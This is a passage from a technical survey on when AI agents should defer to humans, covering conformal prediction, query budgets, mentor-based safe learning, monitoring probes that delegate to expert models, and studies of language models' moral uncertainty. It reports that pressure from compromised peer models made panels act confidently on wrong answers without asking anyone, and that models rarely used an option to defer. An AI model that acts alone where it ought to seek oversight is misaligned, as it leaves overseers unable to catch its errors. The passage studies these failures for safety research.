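Suppose an interrupted conversation has a harm of 0.1, a disrupted vigil has a harm of 1, and asking a human has none. With 99 scenes and a limit of 0.05, the total harm in those scenes may be at most 4. Forty interrupted conversations or four disrupted vigils would reach this total. These count equally in the formula, so the designer's scale of harm has to be right. A large possible harm also requires more data. If a violation has a harm of 100 and the limit is 2, the designer needs at least 49 scenes, even if the robot commits no violations in them.

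Designers often most want to limit the error rate among the decisions that the robot makes alone, but this rate breaks the rule that more caution must never increase the error. If a more cautious robot starts asking about ten scenes that it would have judged correctly, its errors become a larger share of the decisions it still makes alone. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the rate can still be limited if the threshold is stable, meaning that it hardly changes when one judged case is removed from the data.

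For this error rate, the proof gives an allowance of 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves, in a ranking of the cases by confidence, when any one case is removed. With α = 0.1, n = 999 cases and an average K of 5, the allowance is 0.009. With 19 cases and an average K of 1, it is 0.09, almost as large as α. Angelopoulos adds the allowance directly to α, but the loss function in the proof seems to support only a weaker limit, in which the allowance is first divided by the share of cases that the system decides alone. If that share is one half, 0.009 becomes 0.018.

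### Conformal Arbitrage

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use conformal risk control to divide decisions between two judges. A Primary model pursues the task, and a more cautious Guardian, which can be another model or a person, looks after safety. The Primary scores all available actions, and those within λ of its top score become candidates. If there is only one candidate, the system takes it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses among the candidates. (KnowNo, a system for robots that ask for help, also uses conformal prediction to decide when to involve a person.)

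Suppose λ is 0.2 and the Primary gives vacuuming 0.8, dusting 0.65 and waiting 0.5. The Guardian then chooses between vacuuming and dusting. The loss in a judged case is the Guardian's highest score for any action minus its highest score for a candidate. The guarantee is therefore relative to the Guardian's scores. If the Guardian is a norm model, the guarantee does not cover that model's mistakes.

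Overman and Bayati tested the method on 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, where annotators had marked one reply as more helpful and the other as safer. GPT-4.1 served as the Primary and scored only helpfulness. The Guardian was a rule that always picked the reply with the lower severity label. Harm is the chosen reply's severity minus the safer reply's, on a scale from 0 to 3. Because the same labels measured the harm, this Guardian could not make a mistake, whereas a person could. The last column below is calculated from the Primary's average harm.

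| Limit on harm | Share sent to the Guardian | Remaining harm | Remaining harm if the same share went at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Primary alone) | 0% | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 35.6% | 0.482 | 0.435 |
| 0.3 | 71.7% | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 0.080 | 0.055 |

Harm stayed below every limit, but sending the same share of cases to the Guardian at random would have led to less harm. This is probably because the system defers when the Primary is unsure which reply is more *helpful*. It keeps the cases where one reply is clearly more helpful, and in these data that reply was usually the more harmful one. The system did give more helpful answers. At a limit of 0.3, it picked the more helpful reply 32.5% of the time, compared with about 26% for random deferral of the same share. It also beat random deferral at equal harm, the comparison Overman and Bayati make. But an agent that can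 ask only a few questions and wants to use them to avoid violations should ask when it is unsure about the norm.

### When no single label is true

All of these guarantees refer to a "true label", which an ambiguous case doesn't have. Suppose 8 out of 15 raters accept the vacuuming in the room with the two old friends. Majority voting labels the scene "acceptable", and a set containing only that label counts as correct even though seven people object. If half of all scenes are like this and the other half are unanimous, a robot that always names the majority view covers 100% of the voted labels but only about 77% of the individual verdicts.

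Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this gap in dermatology. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for each of 1,949 test cases, from 419 possible skin conditions. The researchers treated the top-ranked diagnosis as the true label and set the threshold for 73% coverage. The resulting sets covered only 62% of the experts' combined opinion, and some left out serious conditions that experts had considered plausible.

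Their solution, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels for each judged case at random, in proportion to the experts' opinions. If 7 out of 15 people object to the vacuuming, "unacceptable" comes up in 7 of 15 draws on average. The method raised coverage of the combined opinion to the target and increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

Drawing one label per case gives the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − α, but the threshold depends heavily on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per case makes the threshold more stable, but Stutz and colleagues could then prove coverage of only 1 − 2α. The coverage they measured stayed close to 1 − α, and a variant that sets aside more of the data comes close to the full guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) obtains the 1 − α guarantee with several draws by using e-values, a different measure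 of statistical evidence.

For the household robot, drawn labels would put more minority verdicts into the judged cases. This tends to raise the threshold, so the robot would more often keep both labels and ask. But the set would contain both labels at the vigil and in the room with the two friends, so the robot could not tell from the set whom to ask. Calibrating on the host's own verdicts would work better, if the robot can get enough of them, because each case would then come much closer to having a single true label.

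A model's prediction sets also grow on divided cases only if the model is less confident there. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested this with four language models on four collections of online comments that people had rated for hate speech, offensiveness and similar qualities. All four models became more uncertain as the raters disagreed more. But when the models chose a rating that none of the raters had given, the two larger models were more confident than the two smaller ones. Confident mistakes like these are the most likely to end up in one-label sets. The larger models had only seven and eight billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

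### Panels of models

Two studies from 2026 tested conformal prediction on panels of language models that receive each other's answers. Both used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they provide more evidence about the decision rule than about norms.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, call their method Conformal Social Choice. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) discuss a question over four rounds and state a probability for each option. The method averages these probabilities and uses split conformal prediction to produce a set of options. If the set has one option, the panel answers by itself. If it has several, the panel passes them to a human, and if it has none, the panel requests a full review.

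On 4,158 test questions from eight professional subjects, each with ten options, coverage stayed between 93.0% and 97.6% for a target of 95%. By the last round, all three models had agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases. In 81.9% of these, the prediction set contained more than one option, so the panel would have referred the question to a human. It would also have referred 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where the models agreed on the right answer. In total, the panel would have referred nearly four in ten unanimous answers. About 15% of all unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of those it would not have referred.

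A much simpler rule, acting only when the top option had an average probability of at least 0.95, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and needlessly referred 26.8% of the right ones to a human. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee on coverage and a shortlist for the human. When the only options are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the shortlist contains both, so it is useless.

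The results also varied widely by subject. When the panel stopped at the first round that left one option, it answered only 6.2% of law questions by itself, and 90.0% of the answers it gave before the last round were right. In mathematics it answered 98.2% of questions by itself, but the sets caught only 11.4% of the wrong agreements. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for a round fixed in advance. It does not cover stopping at the first one-option set, because the stopping round then depends on the data.

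Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested what happens when the other panel members are wrong. They set the threshold using answers that four small open-weight models gave alone, then showed the models invented conversations in which all their peers gave the same answer. Coverage rose when the peers were right but fell from 90% to 74% when they were wrong. The usual correction for a changed mix of cases did not apply, because the questions were the same. Giving each model its own threshold still left coverage well below 90% for three of the four.

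Hu and Su also pooled the four models into one predictor. On questions where this predictor had little confidence but its sets still usually included the right answer, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, a larger failure than the average showed. When the peers turned the pooled answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12% of the time, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For the largest single model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 71%.

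This does not refute Conformal Social Choice, because Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each round of real discussion, so their judged cases already include ordinary peer influence. The failure occurs only under a kind of pressure that was absent when the designer set the threshold, such as a compromised panel member. A household robot would face a similar problem if its norm model had learned from quiet scenes and a guest kept insisting that nobody minds the noise. Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by recalibrating on answers given under pressure, but the panel then acted by itself on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure.

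## Query budgets: how many questions are enough

An agent can often reduce its errors by asking more questions, as Hu and Su's panel did, but someone has to answer them. Designers therefore set a query budget, either a limit on the number of questions or a penalty for each one. They can also set a target error rate and have the agent ask as many questions as it needs to reach it.

### Quotas, prices and error targets

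Suppose the household robot may ask 50 questions in 1,000 decisions. If it received all 1,000 at once, it could estimate how much an answer would reduce its expected loss in each case and ask about the 50 with the largest reductions. In a home the decisions arrive one at a time, so the designer sets a cut-off by estimating the same reduction for a large set of past scenes and finding the value that only 5% of them exceed. The robot then asks whenever its estimate for a new scene is above that value.

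The number of questions will vary. If the scenes are independent, there is about a 46% chance that more than 50 of the next 1,000 exceed the cut-off. A stricter cut-off, which only 4.2% of scenes exceed, lowers that chance to about 9%. The robot could instead stop asking after 50 questions, but it might then be unable to ask about a vigil on the last evening.

The robot can ask whenever the expected benefit of a question exceeds a set threshold. The expected-loss rule already works this way, with a threshold of 2. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier policy that simulates a user's replies to possible questions and asks only if the expected gain exceeds a stated threshold. Under such a rule, the robot may ask many questions in a week with many visitors.

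Every quota implies a minimum benefit that a question must have before the robot asks it. If the 5% quota sets that minimum at 6, the robot skips questions with a benefit of 4 or 5, even though the loss from disturbing someone is only 2. The quota is then too tight, assuming that the designer's losses are right.

How often the robot must ask depends heavily on which cases the error target covers. Suppose the robot, acting alone, would get 40 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and an answer would correct all 40. If the target allows errors in 5% of all decisions, the robot never needs to ask. If the target allows it to miss 5% of the cases where an answer would have helped, it can leave only two of the 40 mistakes uncorrected.

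### Ranking by benefit instead of doubt

A quota works badly if the robot uses it on the cases where its norm score is closest to 0.5. The invented cases below use the earlier losses of 100 for a violation and 10 for a needless refusal, except for the cushion case, where the losses are 2 and 1. The robot follows whatever answer it gets, and the benefit doesn't account for the burden of asking.

| Scene and person available | Norm score | Answerer's error rate | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after asking | Benefit of asking |
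|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming near two friends; a stranger | 0.50 | 50% | 5 | 27.5 | −22.5 |
| Vacuuming at a vigil; a passer-by | 0.50 | 2% | 5 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Moving a cushion; the host | 0.45 | 0% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Vacuuming during a phone call; the host | 0.08 | 0% | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If a robot can ask two questions and ranks cases by doubt, it asks the stranger and the passer-by, for a total benefit of −18.6. If it ignored the stranger, the total would still be only 3.9. A robot that ranks cases by benefit asks about the phone call and the vigil, for a total of 11.9. It asks about the phone call first, even though it is fairly confident about that case, because it would otherwise vacuum at an 8% risk of a serious violation. It doesn't ask about the cushion, which is almost as doubtful as the vigil, because little is at stake.

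### Agents that ask a mentor

Theorists have also studied how an agent's need to ask questions changes as it learns from a mentor, a person or trusted system that can take over a decision. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that starts with a list of models of how the world might work and updates its belief in each one as it observes more. The designer sets the agent's level of pessimism, β. If β is 0.95, the agent selects models in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, and chooses the plan for which that reward is highest.

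To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to its beliefs. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds its own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero, but they don't bound the total number of questions. Probabilities of 1/*t* and 1/√*t* at step *t* both fall to zero, but over a million steps 1/*t* produces about 14 questions and 1/√*t* about 2,000.

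Their safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, although the mentor might. The proof uses a copy of the true world model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event happens. Until then, no observation can distinguish the copy from the original, so the agent's relative belief in the two stays the same. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, and the agent's worst-case estimate of the value of causing the event is zero. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the copy's initial share of belief. If *w* is one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.9999 for this bound to guarantee a chance of no more than 10%.

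This would suit norms that nobody thought to specify, because the designer doesn't have to describe the event. But the agent's list must contain the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The protection also ends with the first violation, so if the mentor vacuums at a vigil even once, the agent no longer has a precedent against doing so.

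In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set out to bound the number of questions an agent asks. The agent makes *T* decisions and may ask a mentor about any of them. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and the agent never observes how close it came to one. The aim is that, as *T* grows, the share of decisions the agent asks about falls to zero and its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

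If the share of decisions on which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, there are environments in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof represents situations as points on a line divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and what the agent learns in one section doesn't help it in the next.

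Suppose there are a million decisions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections, so it chooses the risky action about 450,000 times. If these choices carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is about 0.001%.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result with two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where no error is irreparable. (For some of these classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places.) The other assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Write μ(*s*, *a*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *m*(*s*) for the mentor's action there. For some constant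 *L*,

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′).

The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices, partly by asking the mentor at random times. Before it acts on a prediction, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor instead of acting. Learning keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the similarity check limits the damage from each.

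Without some assumption about similarity between situations, a single departure from the mentor's choice could make catastrophe certain. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove impossible even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn. An agent that can undo its errors could learn about an action by trying it, but here errors may be permanent, so the agent has to judge the action from what it knows about other situations.

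*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improved the bound. The number of questions grows no faster than *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), apart from constant factors, where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With those factors set to one, a million decisions allow 100,000 questions if *n* is 2 and about 530,000 if *n* is 10. With ten dimensions, the bound falls to 5% of decisions only after about 4 × 10²⁸ decisions. These are worst cases, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions, but the formula does not give a usable budget for a household.

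The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn reward while avoiding catastrophe. Suppose an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot learn which is which by trial, but a mentor can show it. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the fraction of the time it asks for help falls to zero. This is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's result on reward, which compares the agent only with a mentor starting from the agent's current position. An agent that has already caused an irreversible catastrophe can meet that standard, because the mentor could do no better from there.

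Similarity is the hardest part to carry over to norms. The agent needs only a measure of distance to earlier situations, but it has to be a good one. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would place the two spots far apart. Norms probably involve many such jumps. For example, a host might have let a robot vacuum during a quiet chess game. A measure based on noise and the number of guests might place a vigil close to that game, and the robot would then vacuum during the vigil without asking.

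The proofs also assume that the mentor's choice depends only on the situation. If two hosts disagree about vacuuming near friends, the robot can predict the answer only if its description of the situation includes which host is answering.

### Capping expert calls or capping risk

Experiments on query budgets have mostly used language models. In the three sets of tests described below, a stronger model, a software tool or a stored answer replaced the person, or nobody answered. None of the tasks measured judgments about norms.

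*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tests budgets for monitoring conversations. A safety probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, estimates whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that it might compromise safety. The probe uses almost no compute, while the expert, a separate language model, uses more. An earlier method by McKenzie and colleagues (2025) waits for a batch of conversations and sends a fixed number of the most uncertain ones to the expert.

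Pona and colleagues rank cases by how much the expert would help. They define the delegation value as the expert's probability for the correct label minus the probe's. They train a second probe to predict this value, and the system calls the expert whenever the prediction exceeds a cut-off, so it can decide on each conversation as it arrives.

In one example, the probe correctly judged a report on a wrist scan to be low-stakes, while the expert wrongly called it high-stakes. The older method ranked the report 24th of 128 in uncertainty and sent it to the expert. It ranked a conversation about damaging someone's tyres 100th and kept the probe's judgment, which was confidently wrong, although the expert was right. The new method made the better choice in both cases, keeping the probe's judgment on the report and sending the conversation to the expert.

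The designer can cap the number of expert calls and have the method look for the cut-off that performs best within that limit, or cap the error rate and have it look for the cut-off that needs the fewest calls. Each cap has a stated failure probability, δ, the chance that unlucky calibration data lead to a cut-off that breaks the cap. The method approves a cut-off only if there is strong enough evidence against the hypothesis that it breaks the cap. It tests the candidates in a fixed order and stops at the first one it cannot approve, so trying many of them does not raise the chance of a false approval.

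Suppose the household robot's cap is 5%, δ is 10% and the designer has 1,000 calibration scenes. The method could approve a cut-off only if the robot asked a question in 40 or fewer of those scenes. The cap applies to the long-run rate, so the robot could still ask more than 50 questions in a particular set of 1,000 decisions.

The test data came from four sources: chats about online harm, clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and interactions with software tools. With a strong expert and calls capped at 35% of cases, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the older one. With a weak expert that did worse than the probe on average, it was 6.6 points more accurate. Even when the cap was 80%, the new method called the weak expert on at most about 35% of cases, whereas the older method used every call it was allowed.

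Part of the improvement came from sending the expert more harm chats and fewer tool interactions, since the expert helped much more with the harm chats. With the strong expert and a cap of 20%, the older method sent the expert 35.3% of the tool interactions and 11.4% of the harm chats, while the new method sent 7.5% of the tool interactions and 31.8% of the harm chats. The predictions of delegation value were still rough. For the strong expert, their rank correlation with the true values was only 0.33.

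Both guarantees held when Pona and colleagues repeated the calibration on 500 random splits of the data. With a cap of 30% on calls and δ set to 10%, the full method exceeded the cap in 3.0% of trials with the strong expert and 4.0% with the weak one. In the other mode, which required at least 80% accuracy with the same δ, the method fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a simpler procedure that accepted any cut-off whose calibration error looked low enough.

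The more reliable method found no acceptable cut-off in 34% of trials. When it did find one, it referred 45.2% of cases to the expert, compared with 20.8% for the simpler procedure. For norms, ambiguous cases would again have no correct answer to use for calibration.

The cheap model could also be a reward model, which scores a language model's replies during training, with a stronger language model judging selected pairs of replies. Pona and colleagues mention that Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) applied the same ordered testing to a chain of language-model judges. The reward model's doubt would probably be a poor guide to which pairs to send to the judge here too, because it is likely to be unsure about replies of nearly equal quality, where the judge's choice makes little difference.

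### Learning when help is useful

To train a predictor of benefit in advance, the designer needs cases where they know what the expert would have said. Kiyani and colleagues instead have the agent learn while it works. They set a target for the missed-support error, the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. They prove that the agent meets this target with the fewest requests by asking whenever the probability that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold. Each request counts the same, so the agent should start with those most likely to help.

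An agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have been useful. The algorithm therefore asks for help in a random fraction, *q*, of the cases below its threshold. It lowers the threshold when help is useful in one of these cases, and raises it slightly when help is useful in a case above the threshold. With *q* at 0.1, each useful random request represents about ten similar cases that the agent would have missed, and the algorithm adjusts the threshold accordingly.

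The guarantee needs no assumption about how the cases arise, but it takes a long time to become informative. With *q* at 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a 10% failure probability, the formula allows the missed-support error to exceed its target by 63 percentage points after 1,000 cases where help would have been useful. The allowance falls to 5.5 points after 100,000 such cases, which would take 2.5 million decisions if help were useful in 4% of them. Random requests also set a minimum number of questions. A robot with *q* at 0.1 asks in at least about 10% of cases, so it can't stay within a 5% quota.

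Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and mathematics. The models often chose badly when they decided for themselves whether to ask for help. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help with 65.4% of the mathematics problems, although help would have corrected its answer in only 4.2%, and it still didn't ask for help with 14.3% of those. Qwen 2.5 7B asked for help with 28.4% of the problems, but didn't ask in 71.4% of the cases where help would have corrected its answer.

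In each test, the algorithm's target was the miss rate of the model's own decisions. One family of scoring methods, which learned from a numerical representation of each task, met this target with fewer requests in all 12 combinations of task and model. Another, which started from the model's stated confidence and corrected it, did so in 11. However, some targets were very loose because the models themselves missed so much useful help. In the mathematics test with Qwen, the algorithm could miss more than 70% of it and still meet the target.

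The household task is the closest to the case of the robot in the living room. The model had to plan a chore, and asking for help revealed where objects were and what constraints applied, as if a resident had replied. Help would have improved GPT-4o mini's plan in 61.4% of cases. The model asked for help in 48.6% of all cases, and failed to ask in 46.3% of those where help would have improved the plan. Plans were scored by how closely they matched a reference list of actions, so a plan that offended the guests could still score well.

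### A budget for wrong actions

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on the share of all cases in which a system may act wrongly. As in Conformal Social Choice, the same three language models discuss multiple-choice questions over four rounds. After each round, the method records the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the next one. It finds the calibration cases with the most similar numbers and calculates how often the panel was right in them. It then subtracts one allowance for differences between these cases and the new one, and another for chance. If the result is high enough, the panel acts. Otherwise it continues the discussion or, after the last round, defers.

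The designer's budget, β, has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

δ allows for unlucky calibration data, α is the error the designer accepts when the panel acts, and ε allows for the information lost by reducing a whole discussion to two numbers. The panel acts when the lower estimate of its accuracy reaches 1 − α. The guarantee holds only if ε and the allowance for differences between cases are both large enough. The researchers can test these assumptions but cannot prove them.

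In the experiments, δ was 0.03, ε was 0.02, and the method compared each case with at most 512 others. Even if the panel had been right in all 512, the allowance for chance would have lowered the estimate to about 0.92. With these settings, the system could never act under a budget below about 12.7%. A budget of 10% would require about 1,200 similar cases, and the panel would have to be right in all of them.

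The actual budgets were much larger, ranging from 22% to 38% on the four benchmarks where the method worked best. The panel acted on 28% to 84% of questions and was right on 89% to 97% of those. Its wrong actions used only 9% to 12% of the budget, but Wang and colleagues had selected each budget on training data so that the system would use no more than about a tenth of it. Every budget also exceeded the panel's ordinary error rate, so the panel would have met them all without ever deferring.

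The budgets were above 75% on the two hardest benchmarks. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that there was too little evidence to certify anything useful. On one of these benchmarks, the panel acted in only two of ten random splits of the data.

A plain confidence threshold did about as well as Wang and colleagues' method on the four easier benchmarks. When they tuned the threshold to act on the same share of questions, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of their method's on every benchmark. They argue that their method has the advantage of turning a stated budget into a decision rule before deployment, without a separate search for the right threshold. In these tests, though, they still had to search the training data for the budget.

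## Measurements of whether norm models know where people disagree

Confidence thresholds, prediction sets and query budgets all depend on an estimate of the norm model's uncertainty. If that estimate has little to do with the case, the agent asks a human about the wrong cases, however carefully its designer set the threshold. Researchers can check this without building an agent by comparing a model's uncertainty about a case with the verdicts of many people. In most tests, the models' verdicts match people's on clear cases, but their uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases people disagree about.

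### Predicting a distribution of votes

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 626,714 judgments from other users. In each judgment, a user blames the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information. The median anecdote has eight judgments, so a model can learn to predict how the votes divide as well as the most common verdict.

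An ordinary output layer gives each verdict a single probability, so it can return 0.5 for both of the living rooms. To distinguish such cases, Lourie and colleagues use a Dirichlet-multinomial last layer. It gives each verdict *j* a positive number α*ⱼ*, and together these numbers define a probability distribution over the possible vote shares. The mean predicted share for verdict *j* is α*ⱼ* divided by the sum of all the α values, which is what an ordinary layer would return. The sum also shows how tightly the distribution is concentrated around that mean, with a larger sum indicating a tighter distribution.

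Suppose a household robot's norm model uses this layer with two verdicts, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The two outputs below have the same mean.

| | Both α values are 50 | Both α values are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of people who object | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that 40–60% of people object | 96% | 13% |
| Chance that fewer than 10% or more than 90% object | almost 0% | 41% |
| Chance that ten votes divide 5–5 | 23% | 6% |
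| Chance that ten votes are unanimous | 0.3% | 35% |

The left-hand output fits the room with the two old friends, where the model correctly predicts that people are divided, while the right-hand output fits a scene where people probably agree but the model can't predict what they judge.

Training adjusts the α values to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. Large values fit best if scenes that the model represents similarly keep getting even splits, and small values fit best if half of those scenes are unanimously judged acceptable and the other half unanimously unacceptable. The model can learn this difference only from a dataset with several votes per scene, because both outputs in the table give a single vote a 50% chance of going either way.

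Even many votes don't guarantee that the layer will work at the vigil. The model learns to give small values for familiar scenes that are hard for it to interpret. Training doesn't require this for a scene unlike any in its training data, so the model might return two large values for such a scene by accident.

Lourie and colleagues compared models by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probabilities to the verdicts that people chose. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives all five verdicts equal probability scores 1.609. On the test anecdotes, RoBERTa scored 1.046 when trained on majority verdicts and 1.030 with the new layer. The researchers also estimated the score of an ideal predictor that is given the true vote shares but not which users happened to vote, and got 0.742. The new layer therefore closed about 5% of the gap between the model trained on majority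 verdicts and the ideal predictor.

This small gain does not show that the layer separates the two kinds of doubt. RoBERTa with the new layer learned from all the votes, while the ordinary version learned only from the majority verdict. When Lourie and colleagues trained an ordinary layer on the vote shares, known as soft labels, it matched the new one on the development data, with a cross-entropy of 1.027. Cross-entropy also compares the votes with a single set of predicted shares, so it does not measure how concentrated the distribution is. A direct test would check whether predictions are further from the real vote shares when the layer returns small values.

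In an easier task from the same paper, workers compared two short descriptions of actions, such as asking a family to keep a toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs, and chose the less ethical one. RoBERTa with the new layer scored 0.566, against an estimated best of 0.498 and 0.693 for guessing. The remaining gap is 0.068, compared with 0.288 for the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in understanding long stories. If so, much of the uncertainty in a model's predictions about the anecdotes was model uncertainty, which better story comprehension would reduce.

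Agreement among a few voters can hide a minority, as it can among the five workers who checked the ETHICS scenarios. In one anecdote, someone shut a door in a salesperson's face, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. But even if 10% of the forum's users would have blamed someone else, seven randomly chosen users would all blame the salesperson 48% of the time.

In 2022 the ML Safety Newsletter announced a $100,000 competition for models that detect moral ambiguity. The organisers reasoned that a system that recognises such cases is more likely to proceed cautiously or tell an operator to step in. First-round entries were due by the end of May 2023. No results or winners appear to have been published, and the Center for AI Safety's list of past projects doesn't include the competition. A related competition, announced in the center's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, lost its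 funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. This one may have lost its funding too, but that is a guess.

### Firm answers to divided questions

Agents built on language models can get moral verdicts from a general-purpose model instead of one trained for the task. The simplest way to measure that model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

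Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, surveyed 28 language models using MoralChoice, a set of 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. Each scenario offers two actions. In a clear one, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can agree or refuse. They put each scenario to the models in six forms, using three wordings and both orders of the two actions. They collected ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones.

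They measured doubt by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they divide evenly between two actions. The entropy of all the answers to a scenario is the sum of two parts:

entropy of all answers = average entropy within each form + divergence between forms.

The division matters because a model that always picks whichever action comes first will choose each action half the time. Its total entropy is 1, as if the scenario were perfectly balanced, but all of it comes from divergence between forms. Some of OpenAI's smallest models behaved roughly like this even in clear scenarios, with answers that depended on the order of the actions and on the wording. The answers of the smallest models from Google and BigScience instead varied within each form.

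Most of the larger models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios, and most models were unsure in ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3, favored one action even in the ambiguous scenarios. Their average entropy there was about 0.7, which corresponds to choosing one action 80% of the time. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions as each other, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair, and all four refused to help the mother die.

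Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models firm views that carried over to ambiguous scenarios. If an agent used these four models as an ensemble and treated their disagreement as doubt, it would often be confident about questions that the survey's designers chose because neither answer is clearly better.

The survey cannot show how often that confidence is misplaced, because nobody measured how people divide on the ambiguous scenarios. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand, had a language model generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results themselves, whereas three annotators checked each *clear* scenario. In another scenario where the four models agreed, a worker learns that a friend won promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work, and can tell the colleague or keep quiet. An 80% preference for telling the colleague is well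 calibrated if 80% of people would do so.

Some models were also confidently wrong in clear scenarios. Shi and Scherrer (2024) report in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* that 11 of the 28 models preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game. They suggest that stories of minor cheating may be common in the training data.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with human answers. In the first experiment, respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. There were 14 pairs of patients, and each model answered the full set 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. When a model answered repeatedly, it chose the patient it picked less often in 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of its answers.

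Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model's answers should reflect the range of human judgment because, in practice, many people query the same model. This is their reply to the objection that comparing one model with a crowd is unfair, since a single person asked 60 times would probably also keep giving the same answer. If an agent uses the share of repeated answers as a norm score, the score will be close to 0 or 1 even where a sizeable minority of people disagrees.

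The models' firm answers also did not always match the majority's. When one patient was better off on every attribute, the models agreed with the human consensus. But in several pairs that earlier researchers had designed to be controversial, most models chose the patient that most people had not. For example, they gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained, and less to time spent waiting.

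Dickerson and colleagues then allowed respondents to flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so across nearly all the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the coin more than the other models. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. An agent given the option to ask a human may likewise rarely use it.

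These experiments tested which option models chose, but not whether they could predict other people's choices. A model could always refuse to help the mother die and still correctly predict that many people would agree to help. That ability would be useful to an agent, but repeated choices don't reveal it.

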